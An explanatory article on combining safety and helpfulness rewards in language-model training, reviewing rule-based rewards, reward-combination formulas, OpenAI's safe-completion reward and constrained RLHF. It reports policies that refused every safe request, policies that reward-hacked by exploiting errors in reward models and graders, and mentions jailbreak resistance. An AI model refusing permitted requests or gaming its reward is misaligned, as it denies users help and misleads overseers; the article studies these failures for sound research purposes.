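The fixed weights decreased in equal steps from 1 for an ideal response to −1 for a disallowed one, with unacceptable and illogical responses given the same weight. Multiplying the weights by ten made the policy safer but more likely to refuse. Fitted weights led to fewer over-refusals than either set of fixed weights, but made the policy somewhat less safe.

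Dropping the learned reward on safety-related prompts made surprisingly little difference. Safety fell by 0.4 points and over-refusals rose by 2.4 points. Each figure has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points, so neither change is clearly more than noise. The rules seem to account for nearly all of the policy's good behavior on these prompts, and the result gives little support to the idea that the policy behaves well because the two rewards are combined. But these figures only measure whether the policy answered safe requests, not how good the answers were, which the learned reward was meant to improve.

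The last row is better evidence for combining rewards. The reward model trained on human safety data rewarded refusals too much, and adding the rules cut over-refusals from 24.7% to 8.3%, while unsafe responses rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. Both rewards score whether the model should refuse, so this combination is closer to the cross-checking that Amodei and colleagues had in mind than most mixtures of helpfulness and safety are. With a reward model trained on outdated safety data, adding rules cut over-refusals by about 10 percentage points and improved safety slightly.

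As graders grew larger, over-refusals fell while safety stayed about the same. The smallest grader judged only 43.8% of propositions correctly. With that grader, the total reward ranked a worse response above the ideal one in 33% of comparisons on safe requests, but in only 5% on requests that called for a hard refusal. A policy trained with a poor grader mostly learned to refuse. Refusal style was good with the smallest and largest graders and worse with those in between.

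Changing the mix of prompts had a similar effect to changing the weights. A higher share of requests that should be refused made the policy safer and less likely to answer, even though the reward stayed the same.

### The run that refused everything

The policy trained on human safety data was OpenAI's second attempt. The first one refused every safe request in the evaluation set, so it got a perfect score for safety. Safety data made up only 1% of the comparisons used to train its reward model.

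Mu and colleagues traced the failure to the comparisons for safe requests. They had asked annotators to collect varied responses but hadn't said how often to include a bad refusal, and only a third of the safe requests had one. Across the data, refusals appeared as good responses about three times as often as bad ones. The reward model therefore learned to score a refusal of a safe request almost as highly as a helpful answer. Since a refusal scored close to the best available response on any prompt, the policy gained little reward from telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

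To repair the data, the team took every safe request and replaced one of its worse responses with a refusal from a list of about 50. The resulting policy still over-refused about 15% of the time.

Mu and colleagues argue that rule-based rewards avoid this failure because they don't require turning instructions into comparisons. If the policy refuses a safe request during training, the rules penalise that refusal directly, even if such refusals were rare in the collected data. Mistakes are also quicker to fix, since a better grader prompt applies to all responses at once, while faulty human labels may have to be collected again.

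This is partly convincing, but the comparison is somewhat biased towards the rules. The weights of the rule-based reward also come from comparisons, which the team designed to include the right bad examples for every prompt. And the repair shows that better-balanced human data would have prevented the worst of the problem.

Direct rules also depend on correctly identifying which requests are safe. In these experiments, an automated classifier labelled each prompt as calling for a hard refusal, a soft refusal or an answer, much as Meta's tags determined which of its reward models to use. Human labellers agreed with 90% of the classifier's hard-refusal labels and 85% of its labels for requests to answer. When a label is wrong, the rules reward the wrong behaviour, and an accurate grader makes this worse by rewarding that behaviour consistently.

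### One grader for training and testing

The automated safety tests, including those behind the WildChat figures above, used the same propositions as the reward. If the grader tends to miss a certain kind of unsafe response, training may make such responses more common, and the tests won't detect them.

Mu and colleagues acknowledge that training and evaluation could share errors. They respond that the test prompts did not appear in training, that the tests turn each probability into a yes or no and don't use the fitted weights, and that the grader was accurate on the hand-labelled responses. They also added evaluations by people and other classifiers.

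The first three replies don't answer the objection. A policy that has learned to write responses the grader misjudges will also write them for new prompts, and removing the weights doesn't change the grader's errors. The hand-labelled responses were synthetic, so they can't show how well the grader judges responses from a policy trained against it.

Llama Guard 2, a Meta safety classifier that was not used in training, rated 95.2% of the rule-trained policy's WildChat responses as safe, 0.8 points below the OpenAI grader's figure. For the policy trained on human safety data, which never trained against that grader, Llama Guard 2's figure was 98.8%, 1.1 points below the grader's. If the rule-trained policy had learned to exploit its grader's errors, the gap between the two classifiers should have been larger for that policy than for the other. It was smaller, so this test shows no sign of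 such exploitation, although both classifiers could miss the same unsafe responses.

The human evaluation is also reassuring, though the evaluators were team members and it covered only a few hundred prompts. Neither test covered much longer training, when the policy would be more likely to exploit the grader.

### Which rules to use, and how much each should count

OpenAI's researchers wrote their own rules for a small set of topics. Later work has tried to handle many more rules and a wider range of prompts. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), one model writes a list of rules for each prompt and marks some of them as hard rules. A judge then compares two responses against the list. In one example, the prompt requires the response to state whether capturing carbon from the air is a significant financial venture. The baseline judges preferred a response that never does so, but the judge using the list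 rejects it.

Another problem with a long fixed list is that most of its rules are irrelevant to any given prompt. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) used only five of 100 safety rules for each pair of responses. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored both responses on every rule, and they chose the rules with the largest gaps between the two scores, with a bonus for relevance to the prompt. They prove that, under their assumptions, choosing by the largest gaps gives the most information about which response is truly better. They then trained a smaller model to choose the rules, so each response in a new pair needed only five ratings.

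They labeled 1,000 comparisons using the average of the five scores, then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on them. On the safety part of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the model ranked 95.1% of pairs correctly. Using all 100 rules gave 93.9%, and using five random rules gave 93.3%.

Nearly all of the gain came from preferring refusals. Compared with using all the rules, accuracy rose from 81.6% to 91.2% on one set of questions a model should refuse, but fell from 95.6% to 93.2% on harmless questions that sound dangerous. Both changes were larger when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 of Anthropic's human comparisons. The reward model trained on the new labels scored 90.1% on the first set and 89.6% on the second, while one trained on the original labels scored 72.8% and 94.0%. They also used their reward model to train two small policies. Both improved on SafetyBench,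 but that benchmark has no category for over-refusal.

The following year, some of the same researchers turned to weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a model rate about 70,000 pairs of responses on ten safety rules and computed the entropy of each rule's ratings. Entropy measures how spread out the ratings are: it is zero if every response gets the same score and highest if all scores are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred, with correlations of −0.84 and −0.96 on the two datasets. The method therefore gives rule $k$, with entropy $H_k$, the weight

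$$w_k=\frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

With the default of $\tau=2$, a rule whose entropy is higher by 1 gets about 61% as much weight. Weighting rules by entropy raised RewardBench safety accuracy from 85.5% with equal weights to 88.5%, compared with 86.0% for a learned network that set the weights. Accuracy on harmless questions that sound dangerous also rose, from 70.4% to 72.4%, so the gain didn't come from a stronger preference for refusals.

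The theory supports the method less strongly than the correlation does. Li and colleagues prove that a useless rule gets almost no weight when training sets the weights, but their proof defines a "maximally entropic" rule as one whose ratings are no higher for better responses. A rule can be useless in this sense at any entropy. If the grader is confidently wrong about a rule, its ratings may have low entropy, and the rule will then get a high weight. The correlations also come from only ten rules.

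The two methods can favour different rules. Suppose one rule's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while another gives 90% of responses a 1 and the rest a 0. Two random responses differ by 0.33 on average under the first rule and by 0.18 under the second. Choosing rules by the largest gap would tend to favour the first, while ENCORE would give more weight to the second. Li and colleagues suggest combining the methods by adding an entropy penalty when choosing rules.

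Mu and colleagues' hinge loss addresses how strong the rules should be relative to a separate reward for helpfulness. ENCORE, whose weights always add up to one, leaves this question open. Its experiments tested only the accuracy of reward models and didn't train a policy, so they don't show whether the better weights are also harder to exploit.

Small errors by a grader can matter more once a policy trains on its scores. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) examines rewards for unlearning, or training a model to stop revealing particular information. One of its rewards is zero if a response contains a forbidden phrase, which a program can check, and otherwise $0.4+0.6N$, where $N$ is a classifier's estimate that the response isn't a refusal. The training algorithm reinforces responses according to how they score relative to other responses to the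 same prompt. Even if all of them were equally good, tiny fluctuations in $N$ would lead the algorithm to favor some over others, so the paper rounds $N$ to two decimal places.

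## What does a model learn from a sum, a minimum, a product or a gate?

Mu and colleagues added their rule scores to a learned reward, while Meta used a gate to switch between Llama 2's two scores. How the scores are combined matters even when each one is accurate, because it determines how much a good score on one component can make up for a bad score on another.

### Three responses to one request

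Suppose a user asks a question that is dangerous to answer in full, and the policy might write any of three responses. Response A answers in full and scores 6 for helpfulness and −2 for safety. Response B refuses outright and scores −3 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. Response C, which most developers would want, gives only the information that is safe to share and scores 1 on both.

| Rule | A (6, −2) | B (−3, 3) | C (1, 1) | Winner |
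|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | 6 − 2 = 4 | −3 + 3 = 0 | 1 + 1 = 2 | A |
| Sum with safety × 3 | 6 − 6 = 0 | −3 + 9 = 6 | 1 + 3 = 4 | B |
| Sum with safety × 1.8 | 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 | −3 + 5.4 = 2.4 | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 | C |
| Minimum | −2 | −3 | 1 | C |
| Sum of log-sigmoids | −0.00 − 2.13 = −2.13 | −3.05 − 0.05 = −3.10 | −0.31 − 0.31 = −0.63 | C |
| Gate at safety 0 | −2 | −3 | 1 | C |

The log-sigmoid of a score $r$ is $\log\sigma(r)$, where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function. The gate uses the safety score if that score is below 0 and the helpfulness score otherwise.

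With a weight of $w$ on safety, the sums are $6-2w$ for A, $-3+3w$ for B and $1+w$ for C. C beats A when $w>1.67$ and beats B when $w<2$, so it has the highest sum only between those two weights. At lower weights the unsafe answer, A, has the highest sum, and at higher weights the refusal, B, does.

The range is so narrow because, in a sum, one component offsets the other at a fixed rate. Response A has 5 more points of helpfulness than C and 3 fewer points of safety, so at equal weights A has the higher sum. A's negative safety score makes no difference, because a fall from 1 to −2 lowers the sum as much as a fall from 9 to 6.

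Sometimes no weight gives C the highest total. If C had scored 0.7 for safety, either A or B would have beaten it at every weight. A policy that writes A four times in nine and B the other five averages 1 for helpfulness and 0.78 for safety, and under a sum only these averages matter. So a sum can score a policy that alternates between dangerous answers and flat refusals above one that reliably gives a safe partial answer. Under the minimum, the same mixture averages −2.6, far below C.

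### What the alternatives cost

The minimum depends only on the worse score. If the policy learned to raise C's helpfulness score from 1 to 4, the minimum would stay at 1 and training would not reinforce the improvement.

With a gate, such as Llama 2's, the reward jumps at the threshold. Training therefore pushes the policy towards full answers that score just above it, where a small scoring error is enough to let an unsafe answer through.

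Gates can also create odd incentives when the score for failing is fixed. *RUBAS* (2026) trains agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, and scores each run against a rubric, or list of criteria. A run that hits the token limit before finishing gets −0.5. A finished run gets its rubric score, minus 0.6 if the final response has no reasoning trace. Without this penalty, a policy might leave out its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria. But if a run without a reasoning trace would get a rubric score below 0.1, the policy scores higher by running out of tokens than by finishing.

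Multiplying scores requires that they can't be negative, since otherwise a response scoring −4 and −3 would earn 12. With scores between 0 and 1, how much the reward rises when one score improves depends on the other score. At a safety score of 0, extra helpfulness adds nothing, which is the purpose of multiplying. But at a helpfulness score of 0, extra safety adds nothing either, so a useless refusal gets the same reward as a dangerous answer.

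A sum has one advantage, that its ranking doesn't depend on where the zero of each scale lies. Adding 4 to all three safety scores leaves the order of the sums unchanged. Response A now scores (6, 2) and C scores (1, 5), so the minimum is 2 for A and 1 for C, the gate gives 6 and 1, and the log-sigmoids give −0.13 and −0.32. All three of these rules now pick A, the unsafe answer. Training on comparisons leaves the zero point arbitrary, so anyone who uses these rules has to set it some other way, as Meta did with its safe and unsafe labels.

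Even with the original scores, the minimum, the log-sigmoids and the gate all rank A second and the refusal last. If the policy hasn't yet learned to write anything like C, these rules will reinforce the dangerous answer over the refusal. A gate that gave a fixed −10 to every response with a negative safety score would rank the refusal above A.

### Where the log-sigmoid comes from

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the log-sigmoid rule from a definition of what training should achieve. They want a policy that writes what the starting model would write, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, that policy is

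$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\;p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$$

Training with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ on a reward $u$ has a known ideal result:

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\;e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$$

At $\beta=1$ the two agree if $u=\log p(\text{good}\mid x,y)$, and a smaller $\beta$ favours good responses more strongly. It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. The pairwise model behind most reward models gives the probability of that preference as $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, so the reward for training is

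$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference score also solves the arbitrary-zero problem, because the formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt.

When $r$ is well below the reference, $u$ rises by almost one point for each point of $r$. Above the reference, $u$ flattens and never exceeds 0. If two responses would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, training on the raw score at $\beta=1$ multiplies the odds of the better one by about 10, while training on the transformed score multiplies them by 1.01. A reward model probably can't tell two such responses apart reliably, so the factor of 10 would mostly amplify its errors.

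The formula extends to several goals. If each judgement is independent of the others once the prompt and response are given, the probability that a response is good in every respect is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

$$u(x,y)=\sum_i \log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_{i,\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Adding the transformed scores therefore works as a logical AND. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats each of two references 90% of the time with one that beats the first 45% of the time and the second 99% of the time. Each response's raw scores add up to 4.4, so a plain sum doesn't distinguish them. The probabilities of being good on both counts are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

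The independence assumption matters when scores are uncertain. If a response has a 60% chance of being helpful and a 60% chance of being safe, the product gives a 36% chance that it is both, which is correct only if the two are independent. The true chance could be anywhere from 20% to 60%, depending on how they are correlated. The minimum of the two probabilities gives the top of that range, which is correct when helpfulness and safety overlap as much as possible.

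The transformation limits how much a score above its reference can offset a low score on the other reward. A response exactly at the helpfulness reference has a log-sigmoid of −0.69, and the log-sigmoid can't exceed 0, so further improvement in helpfulness can add at most 0.69. When both scores are well below their references, however, the curve is nearly straight and the rule behaves like an ordinary sum.

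If the references are 0, $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model writes each of the three responses above equally often, ideal training on the log-sigmoids gives C a probability of 77%, A 17% and B 6%. A sum with a safety weight of 1.8 also scores C highest, but ideal training on it gives C only 43% and splits the rest evenly between the dangerous answer and the refusal.

### Testing the log-sigmoid on helpfulness and harmlessness

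Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's public comparisons, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. They trained a 220-million-parameter reward model for each goal on half of the data. They then trained the policy, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, for 20,000 steps at a range of KL penalties. When they combined the goals, they used only the helpfulness prompts. They also tried best-of-$k$ sampling with up to 191 responses.

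The baseline was a weighted sum of the raw scores. The team tried helpfulness weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best, which was 0.6 for reinforcement learning and 0.5 for sampling. The transformed scores had no weights, but the references have a similar effect, since a lower reference for one component makes it level off sooner and leaves more of the training pressure on the other. Both references were the starting model's median scores for sampling, but the team raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning.

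A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, which the policy had not trained against, scored it above the starting model's median on both goals. The transformed sum won more often than the raw sum in both settings (the paper plots the win rates but doesn't list them). It already led in sampling and at low KL divergence, where the policy has little chance to exploit the reward models, so Wang and colleagues credit the AND effect for that part of the lead. At high divergence, the raw sum's win rate fell and the gap became much larger.

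This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the transformation. In the sampling test, the references were the same medians that defined a win, so the transformed reward, unlike the raw sum, was built around the test's criterion. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it would probably miss any fault that the human labels shared.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues report that training on the raw weighted sum led to more reward hacking than training on a single reward. The policy wrote responses with very high harmlessness scores and kept its helpfulness scores up by exploiting errors in the helpfulness model, more than a policy trained on helpfulness alone did. The harmlessness reward had made it harder to score well by being helpful, and exploiting those errors was easier. The transformed sum reduced the hacking because raising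 an already very high score added almost no reward.

The team also looked for two known shortcuts in policies trained on a single goal. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores often wrote their answers as lists, and those trained on raw harmlessness scores often told the user to consult a doctor, therapist or lawyer. Both shortcuts were much rarer with transformed scores. On the helpfulness task, the transformation helped only when it included both the reference and the log-sigmoid. Applying the log-sigmoid with a reference of 0 for every prompt did worse than using the raw score, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid changed nothing.

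### OpenAI's safe-completion reward

OpenAI used a product of rewards to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier models learned either to comply in full or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. In their example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a neutrally worded request for technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same details. Averaged over the two wordings, that behaviour resembles the mixture of A and B above. The new method aims for roughly response C, which OpenAI calls a safe completion.

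In the reinforcement learning stage, response $i$ gets a safety score $s_i$ and a helpfulness score $h_i$, both between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$r_i=h_i\cdot s_i$$

A response gets a safety score of 1 if it fully follows the content rules, 0 if it contains a severe or definite violation, and a score in between if the violation is borderline and low-severity. The helpfulness score is high if the response does what the user asked (direct helpfulness) or supports the user's wellbeing and goals through safe alternatives or a well-reasoned refusal (indirect helpfulness). Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final response, so the model's reasoning does not directly affect the reward.

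Indirect helpfulness fixes the weakness of products described above. Without it, any refusal would have a helpfulness score near 0 and receive no more reward than a severe violation. The next table compares the formula with a plain sum, using invented scores.

| Response | $h$ | $s$ | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, severe violation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
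| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Full answer, borderline violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Safe partial answer | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly following the content rules, but the product enforces those rules strictly only when the safety score is 0. In the table, a full answer with a borderline violation scores higher than a compliant refusal with alternatives. If the best safe response to a prompt has a helpfulness score below 0.6, the policy can get a higher reward by breaking the rules slightly.

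The two columns also rank the responses in the same order. When both scores are capped at 1, helpfulness cannot outweigh a large safety deficit the way A's score of 6 did, so much of the protection may come from capping the scores, however they are combined. A sum and a product can still rank responses differently when one response has very uneven scores. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 beat scores of 0.4 and 0.5 under a sum but lose under a product.

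### What the controlled experiment compared

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a setup similar to o4-mini's, one with refusal training and one with safe-completion training. The architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the training data were the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. Each model wrote four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a reasoning model graded the responses.

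In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. It was about as safe as the other model on clearly benign and malicious prompts. On a helpfulness scale from 1 to 4, it scored slightly higher on benign and dual-use prompts and more than 1 point higher on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking's safety rate was 9 percentage points above o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points above it on malicious ones.

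On the helpfulness scale, a flat refusal gets 1, a response that teaches the user about safety gets 2, and one that offers useful alternatives can get 3. A model can therefore gain a point on malicious prompts by explaining the risks when it refuses, instead of only saying "I can't help with that." This helps some users, but the gain follows almost directly from rewarding indirect helpfulness. The average scores also include only responses graded safe, so they leave out a model's most detailed answers if those are unsafe.

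For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, between three and five people judged each pair of responses without seeing OpenAI's content rules.

| Human judgement | Refusal training | Safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response is safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Response is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The lead in helpfulness is nearly the same in both pairs (23 and 24 points), even though o3 and GPT-5 Thinking differ in many other ways. This suggests that the new safety training accounts for most of GPT-5's lead on these prompts, although the two comparisons used different baselines. GPT-5 gained more in safety (5 points compared with 3), so other improvements may have contributed more to that gain.

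Safe-completion models also made milder mistakes. The share of responses that people rated clearly unsafe was 33% lower for the safe-completion model in the controlled pair, and 50% lower for GPT-5 Thinking than for o3. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the automated grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, the safe-completion model was about as safe as the other model on these prompts and roughly half a point more helpful.

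### What the product can and cannot explain

The reward formula may explain why the mistakes are milder. When a grader marks every violation as equally bad, a mild violation earns the same reward as a severe one. With a graded safety score, removing the most dangerous details from an answer raises the reward even if the answer still breaks the rules.

But the two models in the controlled comparison differed in more than the formula. Before reinforcement learning, the safe-completion model was trained on examples of direct answers, safe completions and refusals with suggestions, whereas the older method used only examples of complying and refusing. OpenAI had also rewritten its rules on illicit behaviour, so that the decision depended on whether the response would make harm materially easier rather than on whether the user was asking for advice on wrongdoing. The new rules allow general information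 that the model would previously have refused to give. These two changes alone could make a model more helpful.

The experiment by Yuan and colleagues is good evidence for their whole method, and in particular for giving a model something to aim for between compliance and refusal. It provides hardly any evidence for multiplication itself, because they didn't train a comparison model with a sum, a minimum or a gate in place of the product and everything else unchanged.

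OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares gpt-5-main, the faster version of GPT-5, with GPT-4o on difficult conversations. The new model was significantly safer on requests for illicit help, which OpenAI credits to safe-completion training, but it did significantly worse on threatening hate speech and on sexually exploitative content. Researchers read its responses in the last category and found that the violations were of low severity. A reward that keeps part of its value after a mild violation could produce this pattern, though OpenAI doesn't suggest that explanation and other changes to the model could have caused it.

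The method made little difference to how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. On jailbreaks about non-violent crime, gpt-5-main avoided unsafe responses 93.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.7%. GPT-5 Thinking avoided them 99.5% of the time and o3 98.5%.

### Safe completions after GPT-5

OpenAI kept the name "safe completions" for later models. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the overall approach to safety as similar to that of earlier models in the series. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section called "Safe Completions" that extends the idea to agents, whose actions must be safe as well as their final responses. OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses harmless ones less often.

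That section covers test results and doesn't give a reward formula, so it is unclear whether Astra's training still multiplies two scores. The section's main measure, the safe completion rate, is the share of cases in which neither the response nor the model's actions break OpenAI's rules. A flat refusal would pass that test, even though the 2025 reward was designed to discourage flat refusals. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals separately.

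## Can a limit on each reward prevent over-optimisation?

Wang and colleagues' log-sigmoid levels off above a reference based on the starting model's scores, but the reward may stop being reliable at a different level. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured the value of each reward component beyond which raising it further lowers true quality. They call this value the proxy point, and they trained the policy to reach it without going much further.

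### Finding the proxy points

The policy was GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained with two rewards to write the next line of everyday conversations from a dataset called DailyDialog. METEOR, an automatic metric from machine translation, measures how closely the words, synonyms and phrasing of a reply match the reply in the dataset. The intent score is 1 if a classifier puts both replies in the same category, such as "question" or "inform", and 0 if it doesn't.

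Human ratings were too expensive, so the average of six other automatic metrics served as a proxy for true quality. Three measure overlap with the reply in the dataset, and three measure diversity.

The team first trained policies on one reward at a time, with five random seeds each and no KL penalty. With either reward, the evaluation score rose and then fell, and the reward's value at the peak is its separate proxy point. They then fitted a degree-10 polynomial surface to the evaluation scores from all these runs as a function of both rewards, ignoring regions with little data. The highest point of the surface gives a joint proxy point, which differs from the two separate ones. It is a prediction, because no run had reached it. The thresholds in the main experiments were 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR.

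Setting each reward's threshold where quality peaks when training on that reward alone can give the wrong limit, because training on one reward also changes the other. Suppose true quality is $-(m-1)^2-(i-1)^2$, where $m$ and $i$ are the two rewards, so the best value of each is 1. If training on $m$ alone leaves $i$ at 0, quality peaks at $m=1$, which is the right threshold. If $i$ instead rises by half a point for every point of $m$, quality peaks at $m=1.2$, because the benefit of a higher $i$ outweighs the harm of raising $m$ past 1 until that point.

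Moskovitz and colleagues attribute the difference they found to this kind of correlation. They used only one pair of rewards and did not vary the correlation, so some of the difference could have come from the curve fitting.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Once the thresholds are known, training becomes a constrained problem:

$$\max_\pi\; v_0(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(\pi)\ge\theta_i \;\text{ for each component } i$$

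Here $v_0$ is the policy's average score on the main objective, $v_i$ is its average score on component $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the constraint threshold. The Lagrangian method turns the constraints into terms of a sum:

$$L(\pi,\mu)=v_0(\pi)+\sum_i\mu_i\big(v_i(\pi)-\theta_i\big),\qquad \mu_i\ge 0$$

Each $\mu_i$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that training adjusts as it goes. The policy is updated to raise $L$ and the multipliers to lower it. In its basic form, the multiplier update is

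$$\mu_i\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\mu_i+\eta(\theta_i-v_i)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. Suppose the intent threshold is 0.48, the policy's replies currently average 0.40, the multiplier is 0.5 and the step size is 5. The new multiplier is $0.5+5\times0.08=0.9$.

Changing the multiplier changes which replies training reinforces. An advantage is how much better a response scored than expected, and the policy learns from the advantage on the main objective plus each component's advantage times its multiplier. A reply with the right intent scores 1 when the average is 0.40, so its intent advantage is 0.6. If its advantage on the main objective is −0.4, the total with the old multiplier of 0.5 is $-0.4+0.5\times0.6=-0.1$, and training makes the reply less likely. With the new multiplier of 0.9, the total is $-0.4+0.9\times0.6=0.14$, and training makes it more likely. If the average later reaches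 0.52, the multiplier falls to $0.9-5\times0.04=0.7$ and the intent advantage falls to 0.48, so the total is slightly negative again, at $-0.4+0.7\times0.48\approx-0.06$.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) plots a multiplier that behaves this way during training with a limit on harmfulness. Many developers also adjust the weight of the KL penalty this way, raising it when the divergence is above a target and lowering it otherwise.

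Moskovitz and colleagues found the plain updates unstable, so they passed each multiplier through a function $f$ that bounds it. With $N$ components, the combined advantage is

$$A=\Big(N-\sum_i f(\mu_i)\Big)A_0+\sum_i f(\mu_i)\,A_i$$

The weights always add up to $N$. If both components have their maximum weight of 1, the main objective has a weight of 0.

### Floors, ceilings and exact targets

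A threshold can be a floor, a ceiling or an exact target, and the main objective can vary too. The team compared three constrained methods with two that use fixed weights, all built on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method | Main objective | Limit on each component |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | High weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL limit | None |
| PPO-SAT | Small squared distance from the thresholds | None |
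| μ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Floor |
| All-PPO | High weighted sum of the rewards, with a KL limit | Ceiling |
| ξ-PPO | Stay close to the starting model | Exact target |

A floor can guard against over-optimisation in μ-PPO, even though it sets no upper limit on a component, because the main objective is to stay close to the starting model. Once a component reaches its floor, its weight falls and training does little to raise it further. An exact target is stricter because its multiplier can become negative, so that training lowers a score above the threshold.

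PPO-SAT shows why it matters that constraints apply to averages. Its penalty, as the paper writes it, is the squared distance between a reply's own score and the threshold. The intent score is always 0 or 1. With a threshold of 0.48, the penalty is 0.27 for a reply with the right intent and 0.23 for one with the wrong intent, so the formula slightly favours the wrong intent. A constraint on the average avoids this because it only requires 48% of replies to have the right intent, without determining which ones.

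### Which limits worked

Moskovitz and colleagues trained each method for 128,000 steps with five seeds. Finding the proxy points had taken ten runs, so to keep the comparison fair, they gave PPO and PPO-SAT the best weights from ten preliminary runs each.

The two methods that stay close to the starting model, μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, had the highest evaluation scores. The constraints mostly held, but under μ-PPO the intent score kept rising past its proxy point, which may be why μ-PPO finished slightly behind ξ-PPO.

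Of the three constrained methods, All-PPO is the closest to a simple cap on each reward, and it did worse than the other two. Its objective pushes the rewards up while its constraints hold them down, and in the example runs its scores and multipliers oscillated more than those of the other methods. So capping the rewards was not enough to produce the gain, and the successful methods also changed what the policy was maximising.

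The joint proxy points worked better than the separate ones. When the team set the thresholds 10% too low, ξ-PPO improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower evaluation score. Thresholds 10% too high also made it worse, because the policy ignored the main objective of staying close to the starting model and pushed both rewards past the point where they were useful. This can happen because, in the formula for the combined advantage, the weights on both rewards climb towards 1 and the main objective's weight falls towards 0 while the policy is short of both thresholds. A 10% error is only 0.048 on the intent score and 0.023 on METEOR, so a developer would have to locate the proxy points quite precisely.

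A fixed weighting also suits a particular length of training. When the team trained three times as long, with three seeds, ξ-PPO was more stable than PPO, but one of its runs became unstable at about twice the normal length. That run's METEOR score fell below the threshold, and its evaluation score dropped too.

### Searching for thresholds in a single run

Using ten runs to find two thresholds would take a lot of compute for a large model. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore tried to find both thresholds during a single run with Nelder–Mead, a search method that needs only the evaluation score at each point it tests.

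With two rewards, the search keeps three pairs of thresholds, which form a triangle. The team trains the policy towards each pair with ξ-PPO and measures the evaluation score when the policy reaches it. The search then reflects the worst pair through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the pairs are (0.40, 0.16), (0.44, 0.18) and (0.42, 0.20), and the first scores worst. The midpoint of the others is (0.43, 0.19), so the next pair to try is (0.46, 0.22). Depending on that pair's score, the search moves further in the same direction, takes a smaller step or shrinks the triangle.

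The run took 256,000 steps, a fifth of what ten ordinary runs need, and still performed well. Some searches found the best point on the fitted surface, while at least one stopped at a lower peak. The team had to start the search near the initial policy's scores, since random thresholds were often impossible to reach, and give up on any pair that took more than an eighth of the run. They warn that the range of reachable thresholds was small, so the first triangle might already have contained a reasonable pair.

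In a further test that added BLEU as a third reward, the search again beat PPO, using a third of the training steps. BLEU measures word overlap and is also one of the six metrics in the evaluation score. The paper doesn't mention changing the evaluation for this test. If it stayed the same, both methods were trained on part of the score used to judge them.

### What the evaluation score measured

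Moskovitz and colleagues chose the metrics in their evaluation score so that it would fall when either reward was pushed too far. They acknowledge that they did not design it to model human preferences. The score is useful for studying over-optimisation, but the results provide little evidence about whether people would prefer the replies.

The samples in the paper's appendix give reason to doubt that the limit prevents over-optimisation. In one conversation, a patient describes feeling weak and the doctor offers an examination. The patient speaks next, and the reply in the dataset is "Ok, go ahead." The ξ-PPO policy instead wrote "What is your condition? Do you have any fever?", which the doctor might say. That reply has an evaluation score of 0.70, the highest of all the samples.

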